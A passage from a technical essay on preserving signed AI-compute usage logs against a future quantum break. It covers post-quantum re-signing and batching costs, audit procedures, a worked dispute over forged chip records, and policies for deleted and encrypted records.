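| Sign each old record again | One per old record | One signature | The signing service, and that the log was still unaltered |
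| Sign Merkle roots over batches of old records | One per batch | An inclusion proof | Whoever builds the trees |

The first pattern does not protect existing records. In the second, a service inside protected hardware hashes each old record, including its classical signature, and signs the hash with a post-quantum key. The third covers thousands of records with one signature. Kao suggests signing recent, high-value records one by one and older archives in batches.

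The case study concerns a platform that Kao's company, Codebat Technologies, built for AI jobs in medicine and drug development. Each job leaves a record of 320 bytes with an Ed25519 signature, which grows to about 3.6 kilobytes with ML-DSA-65 or 8.1 kilobytes with SLH-DSA-128s in its place. Kao estimates the time to sign 10 million old records individually, and to sign 100 million records in batches of 4,096, which gives 24,415 roots. The table extends those estimates to other schemes, using Kao's figures for the speed of one processor core:

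| Scheme | Signatures per second | 10 million records, one by one | 24,415 batch roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-65 | 5,000 | 33 minutes | 5 seconds |
| ML-DSA-87 | 3,000 | 56 minutes | 8 seconds |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 5 | 23 days | 81 minutes |

The batch times don't include hashing 100 million records, which Kao expects to take longer than the signing. Each record then needs an inclusion proof of 12 hashes.

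These are estimates from published speeds of reference software, not measurements of a completed migration, and Kao calls them illustrative. The company has not released its code, citing patent applications and contracts. But even a tenfold error in any ML-DSA figure would not change the conclusion that computing time is no obstacle.

Signing every record in the data centre's 2027 log with ML-DSA-65 would take one core about 29 hours and add 1.7 terabytes. Signing one root for each batch of 4,096 records would need 128,321 signatures, or about 425 megabytes. A single tree over the whole log needs only one signature, on its root. It also avoids a weakness of separate batches: somebody could discard an entire batch unnoticed unless the roots are linked.

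Kao's patterns need three additions before they suit a compute usage log. The auditor should run the signing service, or at least recompute the hashes, because the system's operator, who runs the service in Kao's patterns, is the party under suspicion here. Kao's steps for signing old records also omit checking the classical signatures first. None of the patterns establishes when the new signature was made, so the log needs a date for it from an independent source.

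### Auditing a log after the break

An auditor who arrives after the break can no longer preserve the classical signatures' value, and has to work with whatever somebody fixed in time:

1. Choose the earliest date on which someone might plausibly have been able to forge the log's signatures.
2. List every log head that anyone offers, and set aside those that only classical signatures support.
3. Check what fixes each remaining head, such as a newspaper notice, a Bitcoin timestamp, a copy stored by an auditor, or a post-quantum signature with an independent date.
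4. Take the latest of these heads, obtain the records that it covers and recompute the root.
5. If the root matches, accept those records as unchanged since the head's date.
6. Treat all later records as unproved until other evidence supports them.

If the head is older than the date from the first step, a valid chip signature under it is genuine, provided that the log hashed each record together with its signature. If the head is more recent, someone could have forged the signature before the head fixed it.

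The auditor should also ask the other parties whether they hold a different fixed head for the same log. If two dated heads contradict each other, the log had two versions, and the auditor has to find out which one the operator presented at the time.

### A dispute over day 12 and day 25

Suppose the data centre started a new log on 1 March 2030 and used only classical signatures. On the morning of day 21, a newspaper printed the head covering the first 20 days, or 28.8 million records. The operator published nothing more that month. The break came in 2032, and in 2034 a treaty partner accused the operator of using its quantum computer to change one of chip 42's records from "busy" to "idle".

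If the disputed record is from day 12, the operator can settle the dispute with an inclusion proof of at most 25 hashes (800 bytes) that links the "idle" record to the printed root. The proof shows that the record already contained "idle" on day 21 and that nobody changed it in 2033. The treaty partner may produce a "busy" version with a valid signature from chip 42, but anyone with a quantum computer could have forged that signature since 2032. The "busy" version therefore matters only if it has its own inclusion proof.

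The log might contain both versions, because an inclusion proof does not rule out a second record for the same ten minutes. To check, the auditor obtains all 28.8 million records, about 29 gigabytes, recomputes the printed root and looks for duplicates. The operator might also have changed the record between day 12 and day 20. The printed head covers the chip's signature on the "idle" version, and nobody could forge that signature in March 2030, which rules out such a change.

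Now suppose the record is from day 25. The operator offers a head from day 30 with its own signature, five cosignatures and a valid proof that the log has only grown since day 20. The operator could produce an equally valid proof after rewriting everything after day 20, because any set of new records consistently extends the printed day-20 head.

| Evidence | Record from day 12 | Record from day 25 |
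|---|---|---|
| Inclusion proof under the printed head | Shows that the record is unchanged since day 21 | None can exist |
| Chip 42's signature | Genuine | Could be a forgery |
| Consistency proof from day 20 to day 30 | Not needed | Valid for both versions |
| Cosignatures on the day 30 head | Not needed | Could be forgeries |
| A witness's own stored head from day 26 | Not needed | Shows that the record is unchanged since day 26, if the copy is reliable |

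Without the witness's copy, the auditor can't tell whether the record from day 25 is genuine. Other evidence may help, such as a keyed tag that chip 42 made for the regulator, network hashes from a tap or the site's power readings. If one of these supports the operator, the auditor can accept the record on that basis and say so in the findings.

The agreement should specify how to treat records for which no such evidence turns up. Counting them in the operator's favour would let it skip the newspaper notice whenever it planned a forbidden training run, but counting them as violations would penalise an honest operator for a printer's mistake. A reasonable rule is to require regular publication and investigate every missed notice within days, while other evidence is still available.

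### A break that someone kept secret

Choosing a date for the break may be the auditor's hardest task. A public announcement gives only the latest possible date, since someone may have been able to forge signatures for years beforehand.

The discovery that governments disclosed in December 2026 illustrates the problem. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can tell whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. Valsorda suggests that the official phrase "immediate and widespread" may describe a barely practical attack that few organisations can afford. If so, a few wealthy states might already be able to forge some signatures on usage logs. Hurst is less sure that the NSA's wording points to a new attack, but thinks that people can decide what to do without settling the question. For the owner of a log with 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, that means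 preserving the log now.

*Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* describes the same difficulty with stolen keys. Once the owner has reported a theft and had the report timestamped, the thief cannot get an earlier timestamp. But anything the thief signed and timestamped before the report cannot be distinguished from what the owner signed.

Publishing log heads frequently limits how much of the log a forger can rewrite undetected. Suppose a state secretly gains the ability to forge Ed25519 signatures on 1 July 2027, and the auditor of its data centre records a head for the 2027 log only once, on 1 January 2028. The state has six months to rewrite the spring's records, forge new signatures and hand over the altered log. Every signature would pass the auditor's checks in January, and only a head stored before the rewrite could expose the change.

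If the data centre had published a head every day, all the records from before July would be safe, because a published head would have covered each one before anyone could forge the signatures. Each later day's records would also be fixed within a day, but the chips' signatures on them might already have been forged. The contents of a published log therefore stay fixed regardless of when the break happened, and the date affects only whether the signatures are reliable evidence of who wrote the records. An auditor can report a separate conclusion for each plausible date instead of picking one.

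Because an algorithm may have been weak before anyone announced it, Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two separate sets of evidence, with different hash functions and with timestamps from authorities that use different signature schemes. If one scheme proves to have failed years earlier, the other set still dates the log.

### Records that were false when logged

Preserving a log cannot correct false records in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that once an attacker controls the machine running their log of AI agents' actions, published roots protect earlier entries but do not ensure that later ones are true. They also do not promise that every event reaches the log. If an operator ran false firmware in 2027, or kept some chips out of the log, its record will still be false however well it is preserved.

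That history is still harder to defend once it can't be changed, because the operator has to explain any contradictory evidence an inspector finds and can't edit the records to match. Suppose the operator logged 500 busy chips as idle for 30 days, and a busy chip draws 500 watts more than an idle one. The site would have used about 180,000 kilowatt-hours more than the log implies.

The auditor should preserve electricity meter readings, network hashes, firmware reports and lists of installed chips in the same tree as the records, because the suppliers of this evidence may delete it within a few years and any digital signatures on it will fail along with the log's.

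### Deleted originals

Operators delete data to save space or protect customers' privacy. Gondrom and colleagues designed their evidence so that deleting one item does not affect the proofs for others, because the deleted item's hash can stay in the tree. But the hash alone shows only that some record once occupied that position. If a copy of the record is found later, perhaps in a customer's files, the auditor can hash it and check whether the result matches the hash in the tree.

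An auditor can sometimes reconstruct a missing record from its hash. If the record contained only a chip's number, a time and a whole-number percentage of use, an auditor who knows the chip and time needs to hash only 101 possible records to find the one that matches. If the record also contained a random value, the auditor needs that value too, so the operator should keep the random values even if it deletes the rest of each record.

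Hash-tree renewal covers only originals that still exist, so a deleted record keeps only its old hash. The auditor can hash the surviving list of old hashes into the new tree, which prevents anyone from altering the list. If SHA-256 collisions become easy in 2045, an operator that logged and deleted a record in 2027 still can't forge a replacement, because matching the 2027 hash takes a second preimage, which is far harder to find than a collision. The exception is an operator that secretly knew how to find collisions in 2027 and prepared two versions of the record before logging it.

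Bindschaedler and colleagues separate each small record from the bulky data behind it. The record contains the time, the type of action and a hash of the data, so an auditor can check the record against a published root without the data. A usage log could likewise keep its one-kilobyte records permanently and delete bulky attachments on a fixed schedule. Some attachments have to be kept, however, because if an operator in Shavit's scheme deletes a weight snapshot, an auditor can't determine from the remaining hash what the chip was training.

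An operator may also claim that it routinely deleted an unfavorable record. It should therefore log its retention rules before it logs the records they cover, and add a new record for each deletion with what was removed and under which rule. The auditor can then treat any original that is missing without a deletion record as a failure to produce evidence.

Gondrom and colleagues warn that someone could decrypt preserved data into something other than the original by choosing a different key or algorithm. If the original records are encrypted, the log should therefore also contain a hash of the unencrypted data, computed with a random value so that no one can guess the data from the hash. The parties should store the decryption key somewhere that will outlast the operator.
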